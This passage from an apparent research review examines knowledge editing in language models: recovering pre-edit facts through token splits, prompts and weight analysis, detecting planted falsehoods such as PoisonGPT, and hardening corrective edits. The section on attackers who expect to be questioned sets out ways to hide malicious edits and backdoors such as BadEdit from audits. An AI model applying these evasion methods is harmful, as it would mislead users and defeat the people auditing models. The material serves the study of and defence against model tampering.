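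The search tries to reconstruct the original answer only if it has judged that the fact was edited. It makes that judgement from how rarely the unusual splits reproduce the model's standard reply. A simpler search with purely random splits placed the original answer in the top five for only 36.9% of facts on average. On Llama 3 and CounterFact, this random search flagged only 40.6% of the edited facts and found the original answer for 40.0%, while Toketive flagged 87.2% and found it for 79.5%. The random search therefore succeeded on nearly every fact it flagged, although these were probably the easiest ones. Much of Toketive's advantage comes from attempting more facts rather than from ranking the answers better.

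The method requires access to activations and a way to feed tokens directly to the model. It doesn't need the pre-edit model, which makes it more practical than MEMENTO for someone who has downloaded an edited model and knows nothing about its earlier answers. The activations help, but a simpler version that compared only the token sequences still had the original answer in its top five for about 58% of facts, averaged over the study's models and datasets.

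Direct token input is harder to replace. An ordinary chat service receives text and splits it into tokens in the standard way, so a user can't choose a different split. Misspelling the subject's name would change the tokens, but it would also change the text, and the researchers didn't test it.

The attack may also depend on the model's training. Zheng and colleagues found that base models, which have had no instruction training, often respond to unusual splits with misspelled nonsense. They seem to treat the input as misspelled text and continue in the same style. Toketive's tests used only instruction-trained models, so its success rates may not apply to base models, even if their edits are equally fragile.

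### Closing the gap and its cost to neighbouring facts

Baser and colleagues also tried to make edits resist this attack. They used MEMIT on Llama 3 to suppress a fact, searched for a split that still produced the original answer, and then applied MEMIT again to that split. They repeated this until the search found no such split or they had applied MEMIT four times.

To measure side effects, they paired each of 1,000 facts with a neighbouring fact that produced a very similar internal state. They then measured how far the edit shifted the log-probability of the neighbour's original answer. The last column compares this shift with the one caused by a single round of MEMIT.

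| Method | Splits that bypass the change | Effect on neighbouring facts |
|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, one round | 32% | 1.0× |
| MEMIT, two rounds | 14% | 3.3× |
| MEMIT, three rounds | 9% | 6.7× |
| MEMIT, four rounds | 4% | 8.6× |
| Finetuning the whole model | 8% | 5.2× |

The defence works, but each extra round has a larger effect on facts it was not meant to change. The researchers argue that finetuning is less suitable for targeted edits because of its side effects. Yet by these figures, finetuning allows fewer bypasses than three rounds of MEMIT and has a smaller effect on neighbouring facts. Only the fourth round lowers the bypass rate further, and it has the largest side effects.

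The practical harm from these side effects is hard to judge. The researchers chose neighbours that an edit was likely to disturb, so a typical fact should be affected less. They also report the shifts only as multiples of MEMIT's. An 8.6-fold increase could make many neighbouring answers wrong, or leave most of them intact if MEMIT's own shift was tiny.

A developer who offers a model only through a text interface can avoid this trade-off, because the service controls how text is split into tokens. Once the weights are public, anyone can choose how to split it. If the edit was meant to remove someone's home address, the developer then has to accept either a substantial chance that the address will be recovered or more disruption to the facts the model stores about similar people.

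## Internal measurements of whether the old fact is suppressed or erased

Questioning alone can rarely distinguish a stored fact from a guess or a clue in the prompt, because few experiments so far have included facts the model never knew. Researchers with access to the weights can instead keep the question the same, weaken the edit inside the network and see what the model answers. The model should then replace the edited answer with the original one if the edit only suppressed the fact, or with a variety of others if the edit erased it.

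### Removing part of the edited weights

*One Mask to Rule Them All* weakens edits with a mask that sets the weights at fixed positions in the edited matrix to zero. For ROME, the researchers trained one mask on 3,000 separate edits, each with its own edited matrix. The training favoured masks that made the model prefer the original answer to the new one, kept its predictions close to the pre-edit model's and removed few weights. They then applied the mask to edits it had not been trained on. For MEMIT, they masked only one of the edited layers.

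The table gives results for the unseen edits, before and after masking.

| Editor and model | Weights removed | Prefers original to new answer | Top prediction matches pre-edit model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 0.2% → 82% | 1.0% → 77% |
| ROME, Llama 3.2 3B | 10.0% | 0.0% → 79% | 0.5% → 72% |
| ROME, Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3% | 1.7% → 68% | 3.1% → 66% |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 7.2% → 74% | 14.4% → 78% |
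| MEMIT, Llama 3.2 3B | 8.8% | 0.2% → 78% | 0.6% → 65% |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 7B | 7.9% | 0.0% → 70% | 0.3% → 60% |

ROME edits raised GPT-2 XL's perplexity on ordinary text from 17.8 to 44.5 on average, and the mask lowered it to 25.7, so the mask doesn't work by damaging the model.

Ranking the original answer above the new one is an easy test, though. A model with no information about a fact would still rank one of the two answers higher, and might favor the original about half the time. The expected maximum is also below 100%, since unedited GPT-2 XL ranked CounterFact's true answer above the false one in only about 78% of cases. If the facts are comparable, the mask restored that ranking about as often as it existed before the edits.

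Like MEMENTO's prefix, the mask might have learned something about the answers from its training facts, which covered only ten relations. The researchers checked this with 1,000 ROME edits from ten other relations. With the mask, GPT-2 XL preferred the original answer in 77% of cases, close to the earlier result, but Llama 3.2 did so in only 59%, down from 79%. So on Llama, part of the mask's success seems to depend on the relations it was trained on.

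Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, avoided this problem by training nothing. They used singular value decomposition to write the edited matrix as a sum of simple matrices, ordered from the largest to the smallest:

Ŵ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

A ROME edit adds a rank-one matrix to one of the model's weight matrices. If the edit is large, it should dominate the first few terms of the edited matrix's singular value decomposition, so the researchers deleted those terms. They tested 310 edits, one at a time, and counted how often the model's next token matched the pre-edit model's.

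| Model | Match after deleting one term | Best match (terms deleted) | Still gives the new answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 87% | 95% (11) | 1% |
| GPT-J | 32% | 80% (14) | 2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 5% | 80% (15) | 6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32% | 63% (13) | 26% |

This is the best evidence in this literature that the old facts survive ROME edits. The method uses no original answers, no pre-edit weights and no information about the edit, and the prompt stays the same, so the recovered answers can't come from hints or pressure in the prompt. Guessing doesn't explain the result well either, because a lucky guess might match the top answer but wouldn't match the probabilities of all the others. On GPT-J, the average KL divergence between the model's next-token probabilities and the pre-edit ones fell from 11.6 to 0.2, where zero means they are identical.

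Removing an edit still doesn't guarantee recovery of the old fact. In the best case, about 18% of GPT-J's predictions matched neither the edited answer nor the pre-edit prediction. In one example, Llama 3 originally completed a sentence about Doug Paisley's citizenship with "Canada", and the edit changed this to "Belgium". After the deletion, the completion was "the United States". *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) describes a similar case in which further finetuning removed the edited answer "Philadelphia", but the model then gave "London" instead of the original "Paris". These failures don't prove that the edit erased the fact, because deleting terms or finetuning can also damage the original knowledge.

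Recovery is weaker for some newer editors. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, made 100 edits in one model and tried to undo 50 of them, while keeping the rest, by shrinking individual entries within the largest terms of the decomposition. On Llama 3 8B with CounterFact facts, the share of predictions that matched the pre-edit model rose from 28% to 76% for ROME, from 21% to 59% for MEMIT and from 26% to 50% for AlphaEdit. Deleting the largest terms altogether gave a similar result for AlphaEdit, 51%. AlphaEdit may destroy more of the old fact, or it may spread the edit over parts of the matrix that neither method changes.

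### Excess attention as an explanation

An edited model may still contain the old fact without giving it in ordinary answers. *One Mask to Rule Them All* proposes that this happens because the edit adds an unusually strong signal at the subject's name, and later attention layers rely too heavily on it. On this account, the original fact remains available in the network, but the edit has more influence on the next word.

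The researchers used the logit lens to measure how much each layer contributed to the answer. In GPT-2 XL, ROME made the edited layer's contribution 35 times larger than normal (4.55 instead of 0.13), and the contributions of later attention layers rose sharply. In Llama 3.2, the edited layer changed only modestly, and the rise came much later, in layers 19 to 21. The feed-forward blocks after the edited layer behaved in broadly the same way for the original and new answers. The mask removed the excess attention contributions in both models.

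These measurements don't show that the later layers attend more to the subject. An attention layer multiplies the information at each token by a weight and adds up the results, so its contribution can grow because the weight is larger or because the information itself is stronger. An edit that writes a very large vector would strengthen the information without changing the attention weights. Measuring those weights directly would distinguish the two causes.

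The account also fits GPT-2 XL better than Llama 3.2. In GPT-2 XL, the original answer had an average probability of 4.5% before ROME edits, and the new answer averaged 87% after them. In Llama 3.2, the corresponding figures were about 0.002% and 0.02%, so the new answer may outrank the original but hardly dominates the model's output.

In another test, the researchers kept the mask in place while ROME made its edits. The success rate fell from 98% to 38%, and they conclude that edits need the masked weights to work. That conclusion is too strong, since more than a third of the edits still succeeded. They also report no comparison with a random mask of the same size, which might have blocked some edits too.

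How the mask reverses edits is also unclear. It removes weights that the edits had changed less than average, so it mostly deletes parts of the original matrix rather than simply subtracting the edit. It may counteract the edit in some other way, which would also help explain why it slightly harmed recall in most unedited models.

### Why the text before a question can weaken an edit

The ROME formula shows how a prompt could weaken an edit without touching the weights. Let k be the key that the network computes at the last token of the subject's name. The edited matrix then outputs

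Ŵk = Wk + ΔW·k

where Wk is what the original matrix would have produced and ΔW·k is the edit's contribution. Substituting ROME's update for ΔW gives

ΔW·k = s(k) (v* − Wk*), with s(k) = (k*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

The number s(k) measures how closely the current key matches k*, the key used for the edit. If they are identical, s(k) = 1 and the output is v*, the value that produces "midfielder". If s(k) = 0.4, the edit adds only 40% of its correction. Assuming that the original output is still close to Wk*, the result is

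Ŵk ≈ 0.6 Wk* + 0.4 v*

so the value that used to produce "quarterback" makes up more than half of the mixture. MEMIT's formula is longer, but its contribution also depends on k.

The key depends on context because earlier attention layers carry information from the preceding text into the subject's name. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Keys to Robust Edits*, measured a normalised version of this match on Llama 2. Adding 512 tokens of unrelated text to the prompt reduced it from 1 to between 0.2 and 0.9, and rewording the subject's name generally reduced it to below 0.4. They describe editing as additive, because the new value counteracts the old one without replacing it. But a weaker match doesn't always make the edit fail. ROME's edits still succeeded on 89.8% of prompts with the unrelated text, compared with 61% to 63% when the subject's name was reworded.

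The topic of the text matters too. In *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2025) put a sentence about something related to the original answer before the prompt. For example, when the edit had changed Michael Jordan's sport from basketball to soccer, the sentence was about FIBA, the basketball federation. They counted a MEMIT edit on Llama 3 8B as successful only if the reply contained the new answer and not the original. When the sentence came from the user, the success rate was 73.9%, compared with 87.4% after a random sentence. A shift in the key could cause this difference, but so could attention to the related word later in the network, and the success rates aren't enough to tell which.

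This mechanism can't explain every return to the old fact, because these models read from left to right and a message can change the key only at later mentions of the subject. If a user asks about the footballer and then just says "are you sure?", the key at his name stays the same and the edit acts there at full strength. Any return to "quarterback" must then have another cause, perhaps the late attention heads that Xie and colleagues linked to superficial edits. Ma and colleagues repeat the question after their scripted objections, so in their tests the doubt could weaken the edit itself.

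### What MEMENTO's prefix does to the edit

MEMENTO's prefix comes before the whole question, so it can change the key. Baser and colleagues measured the length of ΔW·k at the subject's last token in models edited with MEMIT and summed it over the edited layers. The prefix reduced this sum by 82% in GPT-2 XL, 87% in GPT-J and 64% in Llama 3.

The reduction was about the same for facts that the prefix recovered and facts that it didn't, so weakening the edit evidently isn't enough to recover a fact, though it may be necessary.

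One possible reason is that the prefix also changes many of the model's answers even when there is no edit. It could therefore switch off an edit without restoring the model's original answer. Baser and colleagues' other measurements fit this. With the prefix, the original answer gained probability in the later layers, at about the same depth as in the unedited model, but it ended up more probable than it had been before the edit.

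They also compared the internal states of the edited and unedited models at the last token of the prompt. Without the prefix, the cosine similarity in the final layer was between 0.66 and 0.80. With the prefix given to both models, it was about 0.99. This confirms that little of the edit's effect remains, but it isn't independent evidence, because the two models differ only in ΔW and their states must become more alike once ΔW contributes less. The comparison also doesn't show that the edited model has returned to its earlier state, since the unedited model had the prefix too.

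### How far the case for suppression extends

In the models tested, suppression describes most ROME edits better than erasure does. The evidence for MEMIT also supports suppression but is less consistent, and the evidence for AlphaEdit on Llama 3 is weaker still.

Locate-then-edit methods probably don't erase facts completely, because they change only one matrix, or a handful, and leave the other layers unchanged. If a model can retrieve a fact by several routes, the edit only has to overpower the other routes. Results from the masking study hint at this. When the researchers removed whole columns of the edited matrix instead of selected weights, they had to remove 90% to 100% of it before the model preferred the original answer in 90% of cases. They tried both zeroing the removed weights and restoring their pre-edit values. If the result holds for zeroing, the model favoured the original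 answer with almost nothing left in that matrix, so the preference must have come from other layers.

This reasoning doesn't apply to synthetic document finetuning, which isn't limited to a few chosen matrices. None of these studies of model internals covers that method. The models they studied are also small by current standards, with at most 8 billion parameters, and the analysis behind the excess-attention account used only GPT-2 XL and the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2.

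Deleting weights shows that the old fact is still in the network, but it doesn't show whether a user who doubts or argues with the model reaches it by the same route, which is the largest gap in the evidence. An experimenter could test this by recording the edit's contribution, ΔW·k, at each mention of the subject before and after a neutral challenge. If "quarterback" returns while that contribution stays the same, the challenge isn't working by weakening the edit. To test the cause directly, the experimenter could replace the key k after the challenge with the one from before it. If the model then went back to "midfielder", the change in the key would have caused the return to "quarterback".

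## Questioning as a test for malicious edits

Someone who wants a language model to spread a falsehood can download an open model, edit a fact and publish the result as their own or as somebody else's. In 2023 the company Mithril Security demonstrated this with PoisonGPT, a copy of GPT-J that it had edited with ROME to name Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the Moon. It uploaded the copy to Hugging Face, the main public library of open models, under an account name one letter short of the original developer's.

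*Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) points out that publishing a model there takes one line of code and no testing. By August 2026 the library held over 395,000 text-generation models, according to the Toketive study by Baser and colleagues. Locate-then-edit methods suit an attacker because they need as few as one example per fact. Youssef and colleagues cite experiments in which a single edit biased a model or led it to give unethical answers. They also cite experiments in which edits installed backdoors or spread misinformation through groups of models that exchange messages.

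### What a user might want to find out

A user who distrusts a downloaded model could be asking any of these questions:

- Which facts did someone change?
- Did someone change this particular fact?
- What did the model answer before?

Questioning is worst at finding the changed facts, because the user has to choose which facts to ask about. That may be manageable if the user is worried only about a narrow topic, such as the results of recent elections. But Youssef and colleagues call it "highly impractical" to assume that a defender already has a list of suspect facts.

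A user can test whether someone edited a particular fact by challenging the answer neutrally and comparing the result with control facts. The controls are necessary because models also abandon correct answers when challenged. In experiments by Ma and colleagues, Llama-2-7B-chat dropped the new answer for about 83% of ROME edits after scripted objections. The unedited models in the FlipFlop experiment changed 46% of their answers when challenged. If both rates applied to one model, it would drop an edited answer only 1.8 times as often as an unedited one. Unusual tokenization gives better evidence because it tests the answer without disputing it.

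Recovering the earlier answer requires open questions, asked in many wordings or token splits. A leading challenge can only test an answer the user already suspects. MEMENTO's text prompt also works in an ordinary chat window. However, Baser and colleagues trained it on edits made with a known method, and a user who suspects tampering won't know which method the attacker used.

A public fact, such as who first walked on the Moon, is usually easier to look up than to recover by questioning the model. Looking facts up also catches falsehoods whatever their cause, but it can't separate planted ones from ordinary mistakes. The unedited Llama 3 in the MEMENTO study answered only about half of CounterFact's prompts correctly, so a planted falsehood would be one of many wrong answers.

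Knowing whether an error was planted matters most when the user is deciding whether to trust the model's publisher. A user who finds an ordinary mistake has reason to correct that one answer, but a planted error is grounds to stop using the model. Recovering the model's answer from before the edit matters most when there is no outside record to consult.

If the original model is still available, it is a better source of evidence than the edited one. When a publisher claims to offer an exact copy, comparing the files' checksums shows whether it is one. When the publisher says that the model has had further training, the user can ask both models the same questions and fact-check only the answers that differ. The original model also gives the pre-edit answers directly, so persuading an edited model to produce them is mainly useful when the original is missing or the user can't tell which model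 it was.

### Detecting an edited fact

*Has this Fact been Edited?* treats detection as a classification problem. The researchers made 1,000 edits with each of four editors, including MALMEN, a meta-learning editor that can make many edits at once. They asked the edited models about each fact in new wording and kept the edits that still worked. For each question, they recorded the final layer's internal state at the last token and the 1,000 highest next-token probabilities. They then trained a simple classifier to separate edited from unedited facts, using only 126 examples, half of each kind.

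The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of edited facts that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. The same classifier scored between 46% and 50% on unedited models.

| Editor | GPT-2 XL, zsRE | GPT-2 XL, CounterFact | GPT-J, zsRE | GPT-J, CounterFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 96.6% | 92.7% | 98.0% | 90.7% |
| MEMIT | 74.2% | 74.5% | 88.7% | 77.9% |
| MEND | 72.5% | 53.6% | 81.4% | 59.4% |
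| MALMEN | 70.4% | 67.7% | 76.0% | 62.0% |

The classifier seems to rely largely on overconfidence. ROME makes a model unusually sure of the new answer, so its edits stand out. MEND also raises the model's confidence in unedited facts, and MALMEN barely raises the model's confidence.

A user can train such a classifier without knowing any of the attacker's edits, but does need to know the base model and the editor. The researchers trained one on their own edits to a base model and applied it to an instruction-tuned version of that model with different edits. For ROME on GPT-2 XL and zsRE, the F1 score was 95%, almost as high as before. The kind of question can matter too. With MALMEN, classifiers trained on zsRE edits scored only 25.9% on CounterFact edits in GPT-J and 6.8% in GPT-2 XL.

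Toketive, which flags a fact when too few unusual token splits reproduce the model's standard answer, had an average F1 score of 84.2%. Baser and colleagues tested every fact twice, once in the edited model and once in the unedited one, so half of the test cases were edited. A detector that flags every case would score 66.7%, because it catches every edit and half of the cases it flags are edited. The next best method also averaged 66.7%.

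The false-alarm rate could well be higher in practice. The test included only facts that the unedited model answered correctly under the standard split. A real audit would also include facts the model barely knows, and an unusual split should change its answers about those facts more easily, even if nobody has edited them.

### When edited facts are rare

In a real audit, far fewer than half of the facts will be edited. Suppose a user checks 100,000 facts, of which an attacker has edited 100. The detector catches 84% of the edited facts and wrongly flags 16% of the others.

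| | Edited | Not edited | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 84 | 15,984 | 16,068 |
| Not flagged | 16 | 83,916 | 83,932 |

Only 84 of the 16,068 alarms, about 0.5%, are real. These rates are realistic, though an F1 score of 84% doesn't imply them exactly. On Llama 3 with CounterFact, Toketive caught 87.2% of edits and wrongly flagged 15.2% of unedited facts, which would make about 0.6% of its alarms real.

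The detector still saves some work, since the user has to look up 16,000 answers instead of 100,000. But it misses 16 of the edits and would be a poor basis for accusing a publisher of tampering.

When edits are rare, a low false-alarm rate matters more than a high F1 score. In the same test on Llama 3, purely random token splits caught only 40.6% of edits but wrongly flagged just 1.6% of unedited facts. Their F1 score was 57.0%, compared with 86.1% for Toketive. But if one fact in 1,000 were edited, about 2.5% of their alarms would be real, roughly four times Toketive's share. The best classifier in *Has this Fact been Edited?* had an F1 score of 98.0%, but with edits that rare, only about 7% of its alarms would be real. The 7% estimate assumes that half of the facts in its test were edited.

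Narrowing the list beforehand helps much more. If a user has 20 suspect facts and one of them is edited, an alarm from the 84% detector has about a 22% chance of being real. Running another test on the flagged facts also helps, but only if the two tests make different mistakes. A fact that the model barely knows may fail both a test that splits tokens unusually and one that asks "are you sure?" Checking an outside source doesn't depend on how well the model knows the fact, so it is the natural next step after an alarm, although it shows only whether the answer is false.

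### Reading the edit from the weights

A user who has the weights can skip the questions and look for the edit itself. Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models*, show how much a locate-then-edit method gives away when both the original and the edited weights are available. ROME adds Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ to one matrix, where k* is the key that stands for the subject. Subtracting the original matrix leaves this update, and multiplying it by C gives

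Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀC = Λk*ᵀ

because C is symmetric. Every row of the result is a multiple of k*, so the subject's key can be read off directly. When an edit changes N facts at once, the result contains a mixture of N keys, and singular value decomposition finds the space that they span. The researchers then compute keys for a list of candidate names and rank them by how much of each key lies in that space.

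To find out what the edit says about the subject, they try a list of candidate questions on both the original and edited models. An edit makes the model very sure of its answer, so they look for the question on which the edited model's uncertainty has fallen most, relative to the uncertainty that remains. Asking the original model that question gives the original answer.

For edits made with MEMIT and AlphaEdit, the top N candidates included between 93% and 100% of the edited subjects. The later steps were less reliable. With 100 MEMIT edits to CounterFact facts in Llama 3, the correct question ranked first for 51% of subjects and in the top 20 for 94%. The whole procedure recovered 32% of the original answers with one guess and 74% with 20. It requires both sets of weights, the editor and its settings, and lists that contain the right subjects and questions. Sun and colleagues present it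 mainly as a threat to privacy, since an edit meant to delete a secret can help reveal it, but they also suggest that auditors could use it.

Youssef and colleagues work from the edited matrix without a list of suspected edits. They removed edits by deleting the largest terms of the matrix's singular value decomposition. They also trained models to output the answer that an edit had installed. They gave a model five meaningless tokens instead of a question, swapped in an edited matrix, and trained the rest of the matrix's layer to produce the new answer. After training on 600 matrices edited with ROME, Qwen2.5 7B output the new answer for 91% of unseen edits, and GPT-2 XL did so for 99%. The rate was at least 87% on kinds of fact missing from the training.

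For PoisonGPT, this method might return "Gagarin" without mentioning the Moon. The user could still narrow the search by listing the questions the model now answers with "Gagarin" and looking those up. However, the training needs practice edits in the same base model, and the researchers made theirs in the original model. A user who has the original can compare it directly with the edited one.

They also propose a test for whether a matrix has been edited at all. Deleting up to 15 of its largest terms changes how the model continues unrelated text, and the change is greater if the matrix contains an edit. The edited GPT-J gave an average of 2.46 different continuations per text, compared with 1.37 for the unedited model. For Llama 3, the figures were 1.84 and 1.36. These averages don't show how often the test would misjudge a single model.

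The table compares the methods that use weights, including the trained mask. Where a range is given, it covers the models tested.

| Method | What the user needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing two sets of weights (Sun and colleagues) | Original and edited weights, the editor's settings, lists of candidates | Finds 93–100% of edited subjects |
| Decoding the edited matrix (Youssef and colleagues) | Edited weights, 600 practice edits | Names 91–99% of new answers |
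| Deleting the largest terms (Youssef and colleagues) | Edited weights | Restores the pre-edit prediction for 63–95% of ROME edits |
| Removing a fixed set of weights (*One Mask to Rule Them All*) | Edited weights, 3,000 practice edits with known answers for ROME | Restores the pre-edit prediction for 60–78% of ROME and MEMIT edits |

Deleting the largest terms is the most practical of these for someone who has only the edited model, and it didn't lower Llama 3's scores on six language tasks.

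### Undoing one edit and keeping the others

Deleting the largest terms removes good edits along with bad ones. Jiang and colleagues designed their selective method for models that contain both. They checked whether the 50 facts they reversed returned to their earlier predictions and how often the other 50 kept their edited ones. They also tried a simpler method, using AlphaEdit to edit the chosen facts back. Both methods need a target for the restored answers. When the original model is unavailable, they take the target from a copy of the edited model with the largest terms deleted.

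The table below shows results for Llama 3 8B and CounterFact. The first number in each cell is how often a reversed fact matched the pre-edit model, and the second is how often a fact meant to stay edited kept its prediction.

| Editor | Delete the largest terms | Edit the facts back | Selective method |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 79% / 31% | 76% / 91% | 76% / 84% |
| MEMIT | 61% / 24% | 59% / 77% | 59% / 55% |
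| AlphaEdit | 51% / 35% | 51% / 79% | 50% / 57% |

On these facts, editing back reversed the bad edits as well as the selective method did and kept more of the good ones. On zsRE, the selective method usually kept more. With small exceptions, neither method restored more answers than the copy that served as its target, so better targeting alone won't recover many more of the model's pre-edit answers.

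Both methods also assume that the user has already confirmed which facts to reverse. A user who acted on every alarm in the earlier example would "reverse" nearly 16,000 facts that nobody had edited. If the edits came from a malicious publisher, replacing the whole model is safer than repairing it. Selective reversal makes more sense for an organisation that has added its own updates to a model and later discovers a bad edit among them.

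In-context edits need a different remedy because the falsehood is in the prompt. A user who controls the prompt can delete the falsehood, but a user of someone else's service may not be able to see it. In earlier work, Youssef and colleagues reversed such edits by adding their own trained prompt.

### Attackers who expect to be questioned

All these detection results come from edits that nobody was trying to hide. An attacker can read the same papers, and the easiest way to avoid detection is to choose a different editing method. MEND and MALMEN edits were already harder to detect than ROME edits, and neither detection study covered finetuning. Slocum and colleagues found that facts implanted with synthetic documents mostly survived debate, except for very implausible ones. An attacker would therefore do better with a false vote count than with a false law of gravity, and a user is also less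 likely to look up a plausible number.

An attacker can also run a published test before releasing the model. If Toketive flags the planted fact, the attacker can edit the model again, using the token splits that exposed the fact. Baser and colleagues tried this as a defence for legitimate edits, and it closed most of the gaps but disturbed neighbouring facts much more. An attacker can accept those side effects if nobody notices them.

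An attacker could also train the model on dialogues in which a user doubts the planted fact and the model calmly repeats it. Sutradhar and Roger's experiment suggests that such resistance can generalize, since their finetuned model maintained its answers about facts it had never seen in training. Too much resistance could expose the edit if the model usually changes its answers about control facts when challenged but never does so on one subject. The attacker could avoid this by making the model equally resistant on every subject, and a neutral challenge would then reveal very little.

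An editor can also disguise the change to the weights. Sun and colleagues developed a defence that mixes the keys of unrelated, real subjects into an update while leaving its effect on the edited subjects the same. They intended it to protect people whose data an edit had removed, but it would protect a forger equally well. With 100 MEMIT edits, the edited subjects' average rank among the candidates was 50.8 without the disguise, almost the best possible value of 50.5. With a fairly strong disguise, it was 394, and the edits worked as well as before. Sun and colleagues also prove that, under their assumptions, nobody can tell from the weight change alone whether the disguise was used. Stronger disguises made edits less successful, and at the strongest setting AlphaEdit's success rate fell to 46%.

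Ordinary finetuning may help hide a malicious edit without any special method. In *Quantifying Edits Decay in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) edited several models and then trained them on 170,000 commonsense reasoning examples. After 100 MEMIT edits to zsRE facts, GPT-J preferred the new answer to the original in 99.1% of cases before finetuning and 98.0% after all its weights were finetuned. An attacker could publish such a model as a reasoning upgrade. The training would explain why its weights differ from the original model's, and would probably make the changes from the edit harder to isolate.

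The outcome depends heavily on the model. In Llama 2, the same treatment cut the success rate from 86.0% to 22.7%. A user who finetunes a downloaded model may therefore remove a planted fact by accident, but can't rely on this happening. Cheng and colleagues found that finetuning only the edited layers removed edits effectively, with a slight loss of performance on other tasks. To do this, the user would first have to know which layers had been edited.

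*Has this Fact been Edited?* describes BadEdit, a method that uses model editing to plant a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when the prompt contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. Doubt and persuasion will not bring out a planted falsehood unless the user happens to include the trigger. If a user asks who first walked on the Moon and the prompt lacks the trigger, the model answers "Neil Armstrong" and keeps doing so when challenged, as an unedited model would.

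## What reversion costs corrective edits, and how edits are hardened

Recovering a model's pre-edit answer helps someone investigating a planted falsehood, but it is a failure when the edit was a correction. How much harm this failure does depends on what the edit was for and who is asking.

### What goes wrong when a correction fails

A model might be edited to correct an error about the highest point of Trinidad and Tobago. If a user who has read elsewhere that it is Pierrepont Hill, the old wrong answer, doubts the correction, the model may apologise and agree. The user may then trust the error more, because the model seems to have confirmed it. People who already believe an error are also the most likely to object to its correction, so a developer can't dismiss such challenges as rare. Someone who deliberately tries to extract the old answer is less of a concern here, because that answer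 isn't a secret.

Edits that update facts fail in a similar way. Someone who remembers John Tory as mayor of Toronto is more likely to question "Olivia Chow" than someone who has heard of neither. The old answer was once true, so older web pages will seem to support it. Naming a former mayor does little harm, but Scialanga and colleagues mention customer-service chatbots as a use for editing. A chatbot that reverted could quote a refund rule the company has withdrawn.

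For a deleted home address, the main danger is a determined questioner. Ma and colleagues class reversion as a risk to confidentiality, and no later edit can undo a disclosure. Suppose an edited model gives the original answer in 1% of its replies. Then 99 in 100 users who ask about the mayor get the right name, but someone who samples 100 replies about the address has a 63% chance of seeing it. The average reversion rate under ordinary doubt is therefore a reasonable measure for the mayor edit, but the address deletion should be judged by the success rate of the best available attack.

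### Well-known subjects are harder to edit

The facts people ask about most may also be the hardest to correct. Ma and colleagues grouped CounterFact edits by three measures of popularity: monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page, the number of links the subject has in Wikidata (a public database of facts), and the number of two-step paths in Wikidata between the subject and the answer.

Edits to popular facts still worked on direct prompts. On rephrased prompts, ROME's success rate for these facts was below its average by about 14 points when popularity was measured by page views, 21 by links and 9 by paths. For MEMIT, the gaps were about 11, 13 and 7 points. If ROME's average was the 74.7% that the study reports for paraphrases on Llama-2-7B-chat, only about 54% of edits to the subjects with the most links worked on rephrased prompts.

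Many subjects in CounterFact and zsRE get between 100 and 1,000 page views a month, whereas two standard collections of general questions contain more subjects with 10,000 to 100,000 views. Published success rates may therefore be too optimistic.

The analysis covers rewording but not doubt, and it doesn't show how often popular facts reverted to their original answers. The natural explanation is that models remember popular facts more firmly, but the support for this is modest. For most types of fact, the correlation between popularity and the unedited model's recall was only 0.1 to 0.3. Models also make fewer mistakes about facts they remember well, so the problem probably affects updates to well-known facts, such as who heads a government, more than error corrections.

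### Restating the question before answering

Ma and colleagues tried several ways to strengthen ROME on 1,000 CounterFact edits. One added longer, related texts to the examples that ROME averages when it computes the subject's key. Another replaced pronouns with the subject's name before the model answered. In the most effective approach, a model first worked out and stated which fact the user was asking for, and the edited model then answered with that statement in its prompt. Either the edited model or a separate one, GLM-4, did the first step.

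The table shows how often the new answer appeared.

| Method | Fill-in-the-blank | After a related passage | Passage, then a pronoun for the subject | After objections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME alone | 67.0% | 55.6% | 21.0% | 16.9% |
| Related texts during editing | 70.6% | 71.8% | 29.0% | 13.5% |
| Pronouns replaced | 66.7% | 62.6% | 36.8% | 16.9% |
| Edited model restates the question | 41.7% | 62.1% | 45.2% | 75.5% |
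| GLM-4 restates the question | 70.4% | 74.0% | 67.0% | 51.3% |

The jump from 16.9% to 75.5% is less impressive than it looks, because the model was shown in advance how to handle the doubt-only message used in the test. That message is one of three worked examples in the instructions for restating a question, and it is followed by the bare question the model should extract from it.

If the 75.5% is a plain average of the two objections, the method must have scored at least 51% on the concession message, which the instructions don't contain. ROME alone scored 41% on that message in the later test by Cao, Wang and Schütze, so the method's gain on it could be as small as ten points. This is a rough estimate because it compares results from two laboratories.

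### Steering the model's internal states

Two other defences leave the weights alone and change the model's internal states while it runs. In SAKE, by Scialanga and colleagues, a language model first writes about 100 rewordings of the edited prompt. The unedited model reads each one, and the researchers record its last-layer state just before it answers. They call these the source states. They then add an instruction that makes the model give the new answer and record the target states. From the two sets they calculate a map

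m(h) = Ah + b, with b = μₜ − Aμₛ and AΣₛAᵀ = Σₜ

where μₛ and μₜ are the average source and target states, and Σₛ and Σₜ are their covariances. The map moves the source states so that they have the same average and spread as the target states. When a user sends a prompt, a detector measures how far it is from the centre of the stored rewordings. If the distance is below a threshold, the system replaces the state h with m(h). Otherwise, the model answers as it did before the edit.

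Cao, Wang and Schütze use the same detector in their method, MEGA, but choose where to steer by studying ordinary edits. They measured how much each attention or feed-forward block contributes to an answer y as

C(y) = log P(y | h + c) − log P(y | h)

where h is the state before the block and c is what the block adds. Comparing edited models with unedited ones, they found that attention in the middle and late layers did most to promote the new answer. MEGA therefore steers the states that combine attention output with the model's running state, in layers 15 to 40 of GPT-2 XL and 13 to 31 of Llama-2-7B.

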